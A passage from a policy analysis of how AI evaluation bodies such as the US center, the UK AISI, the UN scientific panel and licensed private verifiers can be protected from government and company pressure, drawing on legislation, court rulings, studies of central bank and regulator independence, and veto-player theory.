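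The co-chairs were blunter when they spoke for themselves. Ressa told the press that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. In a separate joint message, quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs called AI "a weapon and a tool of domination". The difference fits Brysse and colleagues' suspicion that groups are more cautious than individuals, although press statements are usually sharper than scientific reports. The UN published both the agreed text and the co-chairs' own message.

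Dissent is harder to find in the panel's report than in Bengio's other report. The panel's disclaimer says that the text represents a broad consensus and that members don't have to endorse every point, but it does not say which members disagreed or about what.

The agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio leads both efforts. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised him on the 2026 safety report and sit on the UN panel, which cites that report repeatedly. Both groups describe the same "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the science is clear or wait until it may be too late. They may well be right, but a mistake shared by these few people could appear in both reports.

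### What the panel may not do

The resolution allows the panel to write reports that are relevant to policy but do not recommend policies. The panel has written that the effects of voluntary safeguards are rarely measured, but it cannot advise governments to replace those safeguards with laws. The IPCC and Bengio's safety report follow a similar rule. The rule makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same science.

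The panel also cannot study military AI. It can study how a model helps criminals break into a network, but not how an army uses the same model to choose targets. Its members interpreted the exclusion as also covering military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Governments thus kept the panel from examining some of the uses they would least like outsiders to see, without having to edit its findings.

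The panel's members have some formal independence. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The United Nations University employs the people who help edit the text, but they report to the panel on its content. The panel's funding is less secure. The resolution directed the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited donations, which donors must disclose. So far Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund, have contributed. A large donor could weaken the panel by not giving again.

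The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's mandate at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. By then the panel should have published its first comprehensive report, so governments that dislike it will have an early chance to change the mandate. They would at least have to do so in the Assembly, where other countries could object.

### A network of government testers

The government institutes have their own international body. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The network has no power over its members. Each keeps its own budget and staff and decides which joint projects to take part in.

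The main practical work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been joint testing, in which institutes run the same tests on the same model to learn whether differences in language or method change the results. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of one of Meta's downloadable models. This matters because a company can dismiss a bad result more easily if two governments' testers get different answers.

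The American change of direction was visible within weeks of President Trump's return to office, when the US delegation to the February 2025 Paris AI summit did not include the institute's technical staff. Participants in a later exercise on AI agents came from all of the network's ten members except the United States.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's new name describes technical work that the US government still supported, which probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member.

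Shared membership kept the network going when its first chair, the United States, lost interest, but the other members cannot use the American center's agreements with developers. Most of them, unlike Britain, have to rely on publicly available models. In July 2026, the United Nations panel listed the network among several forums that it called "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

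## Proposals to protect independence by law

The other members of the testing network could continue without the United States, but they could not do the American center's work for it. The center lost a director after four days and stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, and no statute prevented either. That year, American legislators and researchers proposed several ways to protect testing by law, some addressing the government's means of influence over it and others the companies'.

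| Design | Lever it would weaken | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The government's control of the center's mandate | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Great American AI Act | The government's control of the center's mandate, money and staff | A draft, parts of which its authors have pursued separately |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies' control of access to models | In committee, while one author rewrites it |
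| Federal clearinghouse for auditors | Companies' power to choose and pay their auditors | A proposal from a think tank |
| Illinois audit law | Companies' control of access to models | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |

### Writing the center into law

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0 on June 25, a week after Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would establish the center by statute and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 through 2032. It would also change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no action since the committee vote.

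A statute would stop the commerce secretary from closing the center or, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025, rewriting its legal duties. The secretary could still decide which duties got the most attention. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could go on doing roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

An authorization only permits spending. Congress provides the money through a separate appropriation each year, so the center would still have to ask for funding annually. The 2026 appropriation was up to $10 million. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule held the bill to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

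The bill also orders a study of moving the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote growth and may not welcome a warning about a profitable product. A different department would have different interests, but its secretary would have the same control over the center.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more ambitious draft that month, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft includes $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, fees from large developers and auditors, and authority to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Fees would make it harder for a hostile White House to cut off the center's funding, and higher pay would help the center compete with AI companies for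 staff.

But the secretary would still appoint the director. The summary mentions neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty for the center to publish its own test results. As summarized, the draft would not have stopped officials from dropping Collin Burns and halting the reports, as they did.

### Why Congress cannot simply protect the director

A legislature can protect the head of an agency by listing the only grounds for dismissal. Congress did this for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, by allowing their dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner without giving any of these reasons, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial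 and quasi-legislative" and so did not belong to the president alone. Dozens of federal boards later had similar protection.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, four days after the Science Committee's vote, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

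Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution grants executive power to a single president. In his view, officials who use that power act for the president, so the president must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. The Court considered all of these executive acts because an agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice.

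The same day, the Court made an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. An AI institute has no comparable history.

The ruling may still allow Congress to protect the center's independence. The center tests models and writes voluntary guidelines, but cannot order a company to do anything. Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, and cited an earlier decision on powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies another possible basis for protection. Older decisions let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers, who have less authority and answer to a superior such as a department head, and the Court did not say whether those decisions still stand. Congress might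 therefore be able to limit the removal of a director who only tests and reports, though no court has ruled on such a post.

That argument weakens if the center gains power. Under the Great American AI Act, it would license auditors and could revoke their licenses, which looks much more like executive power. If Congress wants both a protected tester and a strong regulator, it may need to put them in separate bodies. Britain's Parliament would not face this constraint in protecting AISI's directors.

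### What Congress can still protect

Congress can impose duties that bind whoever runs the center. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. A law could, for example, require the center to publish a summary of every evaluation within 60 days. A president could still replace the director, but the new director would have the same deadline. Such a law would reduce the owner's control over publication more than any of the three federal proposals appears to.

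A law requiring the center to publish its reports would need an exception for dangerous details, and officials could use that exception to withhold whole reports. Congress could limit this by requiring the center to send every withheld report, with the reasons for withholding it, to committees named in the law. The committees would then know that the report existed, which was the hardest fact for outsiders to establish after June 2026.

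Congress also controls the budget. It can reserve money for testing American models, so that the center cannot spend everything on Chinese ones, and it can fund the center for several years at once. Requiring Senate confirmation of the director would give legislators a say in the appointment. But a president can leave the post to an acting head, as has happened at the center since July, and a confirmation fight would lengthen the vacancy.

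The Congressional Research Service lists two more options for bodies run by several members. A law can require a minimum number of members for the body to act, or a supermajority for its decisions. Both may slow the body down. After *Slaughter*, a minimum also lets the president stop a board from acting by firing enough members and nominating no replacements. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for much of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

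The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in November, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not punish anyone. It would need a majority vote to open a case, and it would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases and report regularly to Congress. These rules would make it easier to notice if the board ignored an embarrassing incident, whether or not its members had job security.

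Congress could also create a testing office of its own. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, as long as it does not force them on the president. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, is a model. A congressional testing office would be safe from the White House, but it would depend on the goodwill of legislators and could not, on its own authority, order a company to hand over a model.

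### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have private organizations do the judging. The government would license independent verification organizations, require developers to hire one, and revoke the licenses of those that do poor work. Evaluators such as METR now enter companies by invitation, but the law would require developers to admit a licensed verifier.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain a verifier that could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. This would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. Smaller developers above a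 lower threshold would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies, and the public would get a redacted version.

Under the bill, companies could no longer use access as leverage, but the government would gain new leverage through licenses. The secretary of commerce would appoint a new under secretary for AI security to decide who receives a license. The White House could put pressure on that person as it did on the center.

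A verifier's license would still be more secure than a director's job. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the findings that justify revoking a license, such as misleading plans, obsolete methods or lost independence from the industry. A verifier could probably challenge a baseless finding in court, whereas a president who can fire an official at will needs no finding. The bill also encourages candor, because a verifier loses its license if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

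The bill would also have changed how the government makes decisions like the one that shut down two Anthropic models in June. It would require the secretary to make a written finding before issuing a final order to restrict a model, and to tell Congress. The order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could appeal it in court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might still use export controls by giving a different reason.

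### How companies could shop for leniency

A developer that must hire a verifier can look for a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies therefore had reason to give generous ratings, and investors trusted ratings that understated the risk of subprime mortgages.

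The FRONTIER Act would bar financial interests between developers and their auditors, and would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The threat of losing a license works best when a verifier's mistakes come to light. Because the bill deals with rare disasters, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, a lenient verifier could stay in business for years without anyone noticing.

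Kalkar and colleagues propose that one body decide who qualifies as a verifier, while a separately governed fund collects compulsory fees from developers, then chooses, assigns and pays the verifiers. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies similarly pay for reviews of new medicines without choosing the reviewer. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original verifier could block its use.

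They add two rules that would matter even without a fund. Verifiers should not sell advice to the companies they assess, because the advice could be worth more than the assessment. Verifiers should also be able to publish "insufficient evidence" as a result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh similarly propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them and assign them to audits. They give *Slaughter* as one reason. They expect partisan influence on federal agencies to grow, so they want agencies to oversee private auditors instead of making technical judgments themselves.

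The Gujarat experiment gives some support to assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. The American proposal is weak because its fees are opt-in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out and keep hiring its own auditor.

The clearinghouse would also be subject to political control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors and is an obvious model, is legally a private nonprofit, but the Supreme Court still struck down its members' protection against removal in 2010. A president who controlled the clearinghouse could influence which auditors it accredited. Assigning auditors by lottery would at least prevent officials from sending a friendly one to a favored company.

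### State laws and the next Congress

Illinois has gone further than Congress with a law, signed in July, that requires the largest developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but that the law names no agency to decide who qualifies. These developers therefore cannot refuse an audit, but no licensing body stops them from looking for a lenient auditor.

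California will approve verifiers from 2028 but will not require developers to use them. Connecticut is trying to encourage verification by letting companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues them.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in these areas, and its summary lists the Illinois law as a target. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed position on November 19 and proposed keeping state laws that are stronger than the federal one. The full text was not yet public at the end of November.

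Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Obernolte hopes the House will pass a version with $100 million a year for the center before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. That is unlikely because of the dispute over how many state laws to override. The dispute had already stalled the Great American AI Act, which most Democrats thought went too far in overriding state laws.

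Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance the rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of companies that use AI to build better AI.

Trump can veto such a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The White House wants a light national standard, and the technology industry wants one that replaces state laws.

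The narrow bill that writes the center into law has the least opposition, but it would leave the government most of its means of influencing the center. Its supporters could add a duty to publish summaries without reopening the argument about the states. Appropriators could also attach conditions to the center's funding in a spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto.

### Objections to insulated bodies

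In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued against shielding agencies from the president. He said that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame and "whom to fire", and that shielded agencies do not escape politics because they often become more subservient to Congress. This is a good argument against protecting officials who give orders, but not against a duty to publish test results, which helps voters decide whom to blame.

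Private verifiers raise a harder accountability problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits such as new medicines against a small chance of mass death is a political judgment, and the bill would have a private firm hired by the developer make it first. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks call for intervention, and have verifiers check systems against requirements set by others.

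Rules written into law can also become outdated. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues against "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place" and prefers competing verifiers who can improve their methods. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach by having each verifier propose its own tests. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the under secretary may raise but not lower that threshold by regulation. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress will have to pass another law to cover those models.

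Finally, a profession can capture the body that licenses it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the few qualified evaluators, who have close ties to the companies' staff, could become a "monoculture". Existing evaluators would probably help write the license requirements, and might sincerely define competence as having a background like their own. This resembles Stigler's account of industries that use regulation to keep out newcomers.

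Kalkar and colleagues suggest grants for new entrants and teams that include people who know the schools or hospitals where AI is used. They would also borrow a practice from forensic laboratories, which slip simulated cases into routine work so examiners do not know when someone is checking them. The FRONTIER Act leaves such choices to the under secretary, who would set up procedures for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licenses. At first, the panels would have to draw on the same small group of people.

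## What the cases share and where they differ

Legislators who want to protect AI testing by law expect an owner to use any lever it still holds. The record up to December 2026 mostly supports this. In nearly every case somebody used at least one of the six levers, and an owner acting alone often needed only days to do so.

| Body | Who acted | Levers used | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Commerce Department, then the White House | Mandate, appointments, publication, staff | New mandate five months after the change of president; a director out in four days; reports stopped within days of the June 2026 order |
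| AISI | The technology secretary | Mandate | One speech, seven months after the election |
| AISI | Anthropic, reportedly | Access to models | A single refusal |
| Alan Turing Institute | The technology secretary | Money (as a threat), mandate, appointments | About two months from his letter to the chief executive's resignation |
| Google's advisory council | Google | All of them, by closing the council | Nine days after announcing it |
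| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | Staff, money | Under five days |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | OpenAI's managers | Money (computing power), then staff | Ten months from launch to closure |
| Anthropic's trust | The founders | Appointments, for board seats outside the trust's majority | Under five months, while the company prepared its listing |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Money, mandate (fewer cases) | Gradually, in the board's sixth year |
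| Outside evaluators | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models, mandate, publication | By contract, before the work began |
| Partnership on AI | No single member | None in public | Ten years without a closure |
| EU code of practice | Google and Microsoft | None of the six; the drafters needed their signatures | By the next draft, about three months later |
| IPCC | Member governments | Publication (the summary) | In a session of about a week |
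| UN panel | The General Assembly | Mandate (no military AI) | Before the panel existed |

Google closed its council and the White House dropped a director without needing anyone else's consent. Where the law limited what a minister could do, as at the Turing Institute, the change took longer and left more evidence, but the outcome was about the same.

OpenAI's board is the exception. It had some of the strongest formal powers in the table, but it lost within days to people who had no vote.

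Open budget cuts were rare. Some groups instead faced gradual shortages, which are harder to date and to protest. The US government held the US center's appropriation at $10 million while its duties grew. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Meta reduced its payments to a trust, though it could not take back the money already there.

### What central banks show about legal protection

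AI institutes are too few and too young for a statistical test of whether formal independence works. Central banks are the best-studied comparison. A government that wants cheap loans or a boom before an election can press its central bank to create money, which later raises prices. Many countries passed laws to protect their central banks from this pressure, and economists can compare those laws with inflation.

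Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, measured central bank independence in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored 16 features of each country's law from 0 to 1, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government, and combined the scores into an index. They also counted how often each country changed its governor, reasoning that a government that often gets to choose a new one can pick somebody obedient. They judged independence to be at risk above about 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, or an average tenure of four to five years. A governor with a shorter tenure than that usually serves for less time than the government does.

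In the 1980s, rich and poor countries gave their central banks about equal legal protection, with median scores of 0.33 for one group and 0.34 for the other. Among the 21 industrial countries, those with stronger legal protection tended to have lower inflation. Among the 51 developing countries, the researchers detected no effect from legal protection, but countries that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation.

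Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, and its overall score for legal independence was above the median. But governors there traditionally offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Across the whole sample, the term set by law had only a small effect on how long governors actually served.

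In the same study, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole benefit of the law in industrial countries. The rules about the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant. If that carries over to AI institutes, the proposals in Congress might do more good by forbidding an owner to suppress reports than by protecting the director's job. That would help Congress, because *Trump v. Slaughter* casts doubt on its power to protect directors but not on its power to impose duties.

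Applying the central bank evidence to AI institutes is a guess. Lending limits stop the act that causes inflation, but no known rule works as directly on the honesty of a test report. The statistics are also open to dispute. Cukierman and colleagues found that faster turnover of governors both preceded and followed high inflation, so an institute may lose its head because it is already in trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports a similar objection from critics of this research, that the countries that create independent banks may be the ones that already want stable prices.

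### Regulators: two studies and two answers

Few regulators produce a result as easy to measure as inflation, so political scientists have compared regulators' legal protection directly with their behavior. These studies have reached different conclusions.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, rated each regulator's degree of independence and looked for conditions that reliably accompany a high degree. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, present the results for 16 European regulators of finance, competition and telecommunications. The measure of actual independence covered how often people at the regulators dealt with politicians or moved into or out of politics, how much politicians influenced the budget, and whether parties handed out the top jobs.

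Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency were less so. Across all 16 regulators, formal independence accounted for about 5% of the differences in actual independence from politicians, a link too weak to distinguish from chance. Older regulators tended to be more independent of politicians. Those active in European networks of regulators were more independent of the industries they supervised, which is some reason to value the testing network that Britain now coordinates.

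In *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), Hanretty and Koop studied many more bodies and found that the law does help. They collected the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. To gauge political control, they combined turnover, as in the central bank study, with the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months.

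Regulators with more legal protection scored as more independent once the researchers allowed for differences between countries. The effect was modest, with a typical increase in legal protection raising the score by about a quarter of the usual gap between regulators. A country's general respect for law mattered far more, and independence was also greater where a government needed the agreement of several parties or institutions to act. By these estimates, the Greek financial regulator would be as independent as the German one only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the regulator the third-highest legal protection in the sample.

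The two answers are closer than they sound. Maggetti asked whether legal protection was necessary or sufficient for actual independence, while Hanretty and Koop asked whether it improved the odds, which it could do without being either. Hanretty and Koop's evidence for a benefit is also fragile. Before they adjusted for other factors, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. When they counted changes of chief executive within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six, the effect of legal protection was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards.

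Politicians can also work around a law they passed themselves. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes national politicians in Europe who gave regulators significant powers over markets such as energy and communications and later politicized those regulators.

These studies mostly concern pressure from governments. The closest comparison for pressure from companies is *Who's behind the wheel?* (Antoine, 2026), which covers 12 bodies that write technical rules for the internet and let any interested party take part. Antoine rated each body's practical autonomy by the size of its staff and the share of its board who worked for companies or business associations. ICANN received the highest rating.

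Antoine found four combinations of conditions that went with high autonomy, and none relied on strong formal rules alone. Three combined strong rules with one or more of an established history, media attention and a subject that outsiders could follow. The fourth had weak rules but a long history, wide press coverage and a less technical subject. None of the four fits a young body with a highly technical subject, which describes most AI institutes. The only combination that included a very technical subject also required strong rules, press attention and long experience, and it applied best to the Internet Engineering Task Force, founded in 1986. An official at one of the bodies told Antoine that its work would be "worthless" if Google, Mozilla or Microsoft left. AISI may depend on OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way.

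The sample is small, and Antoine judged how technical a body's subject was from the vocabulary of its mission statement. The study also did not examine whether the rules themselves favored companies. Independence does not guarantee good judgment. Gilardi and Maggetti point to Britain's former Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice but was still blamed for its light-touch regulation before the 2008 financial crisis.

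### Counting directors in Washington and London

The turnover test is easy to apply to AI institutes. Elizabeth Kelly became director of the US center in February 2024 and left a year later. Collin Burns arrived and left in April 2026, Chris Fall served from April to July, and Arvind Raman has been acting head since. The center changed heads three times in the 34 months to early December 2026, or about 1.1 times a year, not counting any caretaker between Kelly and Burns. Without Burns, who by one account was still completing the formalities, the rate is 0.7 a year.

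Both figures are far above the danger point of 0.25. Argentina had the highest average in the sample of central banks, at 0.93 over four decades. European regulators averaged 0.19, with a maximum of 0.73.

The public record confirms one change of director at AISI since November 2023, a rate of 0.3 a year. Henry de Zoete replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, in the summer of 2026. Beaumont's interim title implies that somebody held the job before him, and a second change would make the rate about 0.65. By the same standard, AISI is also above the threshold, although there is no public sign that a minister forced anybody out.

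Turnover figures are unstable over so short a period. Hanretty and Koop calculate turnover from the average time that chief executives serve, which leaves out the months when a post is empty. Kelly served a year, Burns four days and Fall three months, an average of about five months, so their formula gives 2.4 changes a year for the same dates. Their measure of political vulnerability is also unstable. There has been one change of government since the US center opened, in January 2025, and Kelly left within weeks, so the center scores 100%. Britain's score depends on whether de Zoete took over just before or just after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026.

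Director turnover also misses most of what happened. Peter Kyle changed AISI's mandate in a speech without changing its director. The US center received its new mandate in 2025 without a new director, and officials stopped its reports in June 2026 while Fall was in charge. A list of directors also doesn't show the instruction that staff should report informally to the White House. At the Turing Institute, a minister did demand new leadership, but one resignation in ten years would look routine.

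Long tenure can also be misleading, because a director who always does what the minister wants may stay for decades. Cukierman and colleagues suspected this in some countries with exceptionally low turnover of central bank governors, including Iceland, which had the lowest turnover and the highest inflation of any industrial country. Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 chief executives in their sample who had served 12 years or more and found no sign that they were subservient, which is reassuring about European regulators. Length of tenure will mean little as a test of AI institutes until they have lasted through several governments.

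### The price of needing agreement

A statute protects an institute by limiting its owner, while shared control requires several owners to agree before any of them can act. "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", the central chapter of a 1962 book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, distinguishes two costs, one that rises and one that falls as a group requires more of its members to agree.

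One kind of cost, called external costs, is the harm a member expects from decisions that others make. These costs are high if any single member can act for the whole group. They fall as more members must consent, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody will agree to be harmed. The other kind is the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which rises with the number who must agree, very steeply near unanimity. If a group needs the consent of 60 of its 100 members, it can turn to somebody else when one makes exorbitant demands, but if it needs all 100, each member can gain by being stubborn. The best rule has the smallest total of the two costs, and usually requires the consent of more than one member but not all.

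*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, acknowledges that dictatorship is the most efficient arrangement when judged by decision costs alone. The AI cases fit this. One letter from the Commerce Department was enough to shut off two of Anthropic's models, while the first European standard took 41 months.

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, the harm a person expects from other people's decisions falls to zero when every decision must be unanimous. This assumes that inaction does little harm, which suits property owners better than safety testers. A homeowner who can veto every change to the neighborhood's rules loses little when nothing happens, but a testing body that fails to publish a warning because one member objects causes harm by not acting. Buchanan and Tullock allow for this by counting agreements that never happen as part of decision-making costs, which they think could become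 practically unlimited in a large group.

They also argue that a group should require near-unanimity for decisions that could hurt members badly and a lower threshold for routine ones. An institute with several owners should therefore require near-unanimity to close it or rewrite its mandate, and less agreement to publish a test result. Some of the shared bodies require more agreement to publish a result than to close the institute or rewrite its mandate.

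In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter on the theory, explains that the more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the harder change becomes. This is why European regulators are safer under governments that need several parties' consent, because a minister has to persuade a coalition partner before punishing a regulator.

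Veto players protect whatever already exists, including a bad mandate or an outdated standard. Their number matters less if one participant decides what the others vote on. That participant, known in the theory as the agenda setter, can choose its preferred proposal from those the others will accept. In the EU's standards committee, the few people who write the text are the agenda setters.

### An illustration with nine members

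In this invented example, an AI company has a 20% chance of capturing any given decision-maker, so that the person votes as the company wishes. The company would then control an institute with a single head 20% of the time. If a board of nine ran the institute instead, and the company had the same 20% chance of capturing each member independently, it would need at least five of them to win a majority vote if the rest opposed it. The chance of that is about 2%.

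The company may only want its captured members to block a decision, such as publishing an unflattering report. Under a strict voting rule, that takes far fewer members than winning a vote.

| Rule for decisions | Chance that the company can push a decision through | Chance that it can block one |
|---|---|---|
| A single head decides | 20% | 20% |
| Five of nine | 2% | 2% |
| Seven of nine | 0.03% | 26% |
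| All nine | About 1 in 2 million | 87% |

If the board must decide unanimously, the company has almost no chance of getting the decisions it wants, because it would have to capture all nine members. But it can block any decision by capturing one, and the chance that at least one of the nine is captured is about 87%. Unanimity therefore protects a board much better against being steered than against being blocked, and blocking is the greater danger for a body that exists to publish warnings.

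The advantage of a majority depends on the members being independent of one another. If all nine rely on one funder, who sways either all of them or none, the chance of a captured majority goes back to 20%, and the board is no safer than a single head. Partial dependence also removes much of the advantage. If half of each member's 20% risk comes from the shared funder and the other half from separate causes, the company controls a majority about 10% of the time, five times as often as with independent members.

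Adding seats also helps only if a board's typical member is more likely than not to resist capture. If the chance of capturing each member were 60% instead of 20%, a majority of a nine-member board would be captured 73% of the time, and a single head would be less likely to be captured.

### Steering and blocking in the shared bodies

The EU's standards committee is large, but its votes were not independent, because one company could have people in several national delegations. The committee eventually rejected the international text that the large companies preferred, even though this overlap should have made it easy to steer. The dispute still caused more than a year of delay, which is what anyone trying to block the work would have wanted, whether or not anybody intended it.

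By contrast, independent experts drafted the code of practice, but they needed the main developers' signatures, which gave the biggest companies a veto even though they were not among the drafters. That veto was limited, since Meta refused to sign and the code and the legal duties behind it took effect anyway. Companies could influence particular clauses, such as the one on discrimination, where they could ask for a small change and the drafters could grant it with little effect on the rest of the code.

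There is weak evidence of blocking at the Partnership on AI. Its board balances companies and nonprofits, which should make it hard for either side to impose anything. The evidence of blocking is that, by late 2020, the Partnership had not taken up subjects such as a ban on facial recognition and the power of large companies. Nobody has shown that a company stopped work on either. But in a body that proceeds by agreement, a member rarely has to stop anything, because the subject never comes up for a vote and there is no record of who wanted to avoid it.

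Many companies and foundations fund the Partnership, so it does not have a single funder like the one in the illustration. But the companies share many interests, such as avoiding binding limits on what they sell, and on those subjects they can act like a single funder.

Governments have approved a summary for every IPCC assessment since 1990, and the finding on cumulative emissions survived resistance in 2013. The illustration implies that the IPCC should be paralysed, because every member government has to accept the summary, and with so many of them, at least one almost certainly wants to block something.

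A government that wants to block a sentence there has to argue its case in front of the scientists and every other delegation, and the long chapters behind the summary will be published whatever happens to that sentence. Governments therefore tend to settle for softer wording or for leaving a sensitive passage out, as Mach and colleagues found. The 87% is better read as the chance that somebody can demand a concession than as the chance that nothing appears. The concession matters to readers of the summary because the approved text does not show which sentences used to be stronger.

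The UN's scientific panel comes closest to the division of control that Buchanan and Tullock's argument supports. Governments decide whether the panel exists and what its mandate covers, and they excluded military AI before the work began. They have no vote on the findings, so no government could block the panel's warning of catastrophic outcomes.

The panel's overlap with Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report makes its members less independent of one another than their number suggests. This raises the risk of shared errors more than the risk of capture. Governments that dislike the panel can still try to change its mandate in the General Assembly, but they would need many votes. The United States opposed the panel's membership in February 2026 and lost the vote 117 to 2.
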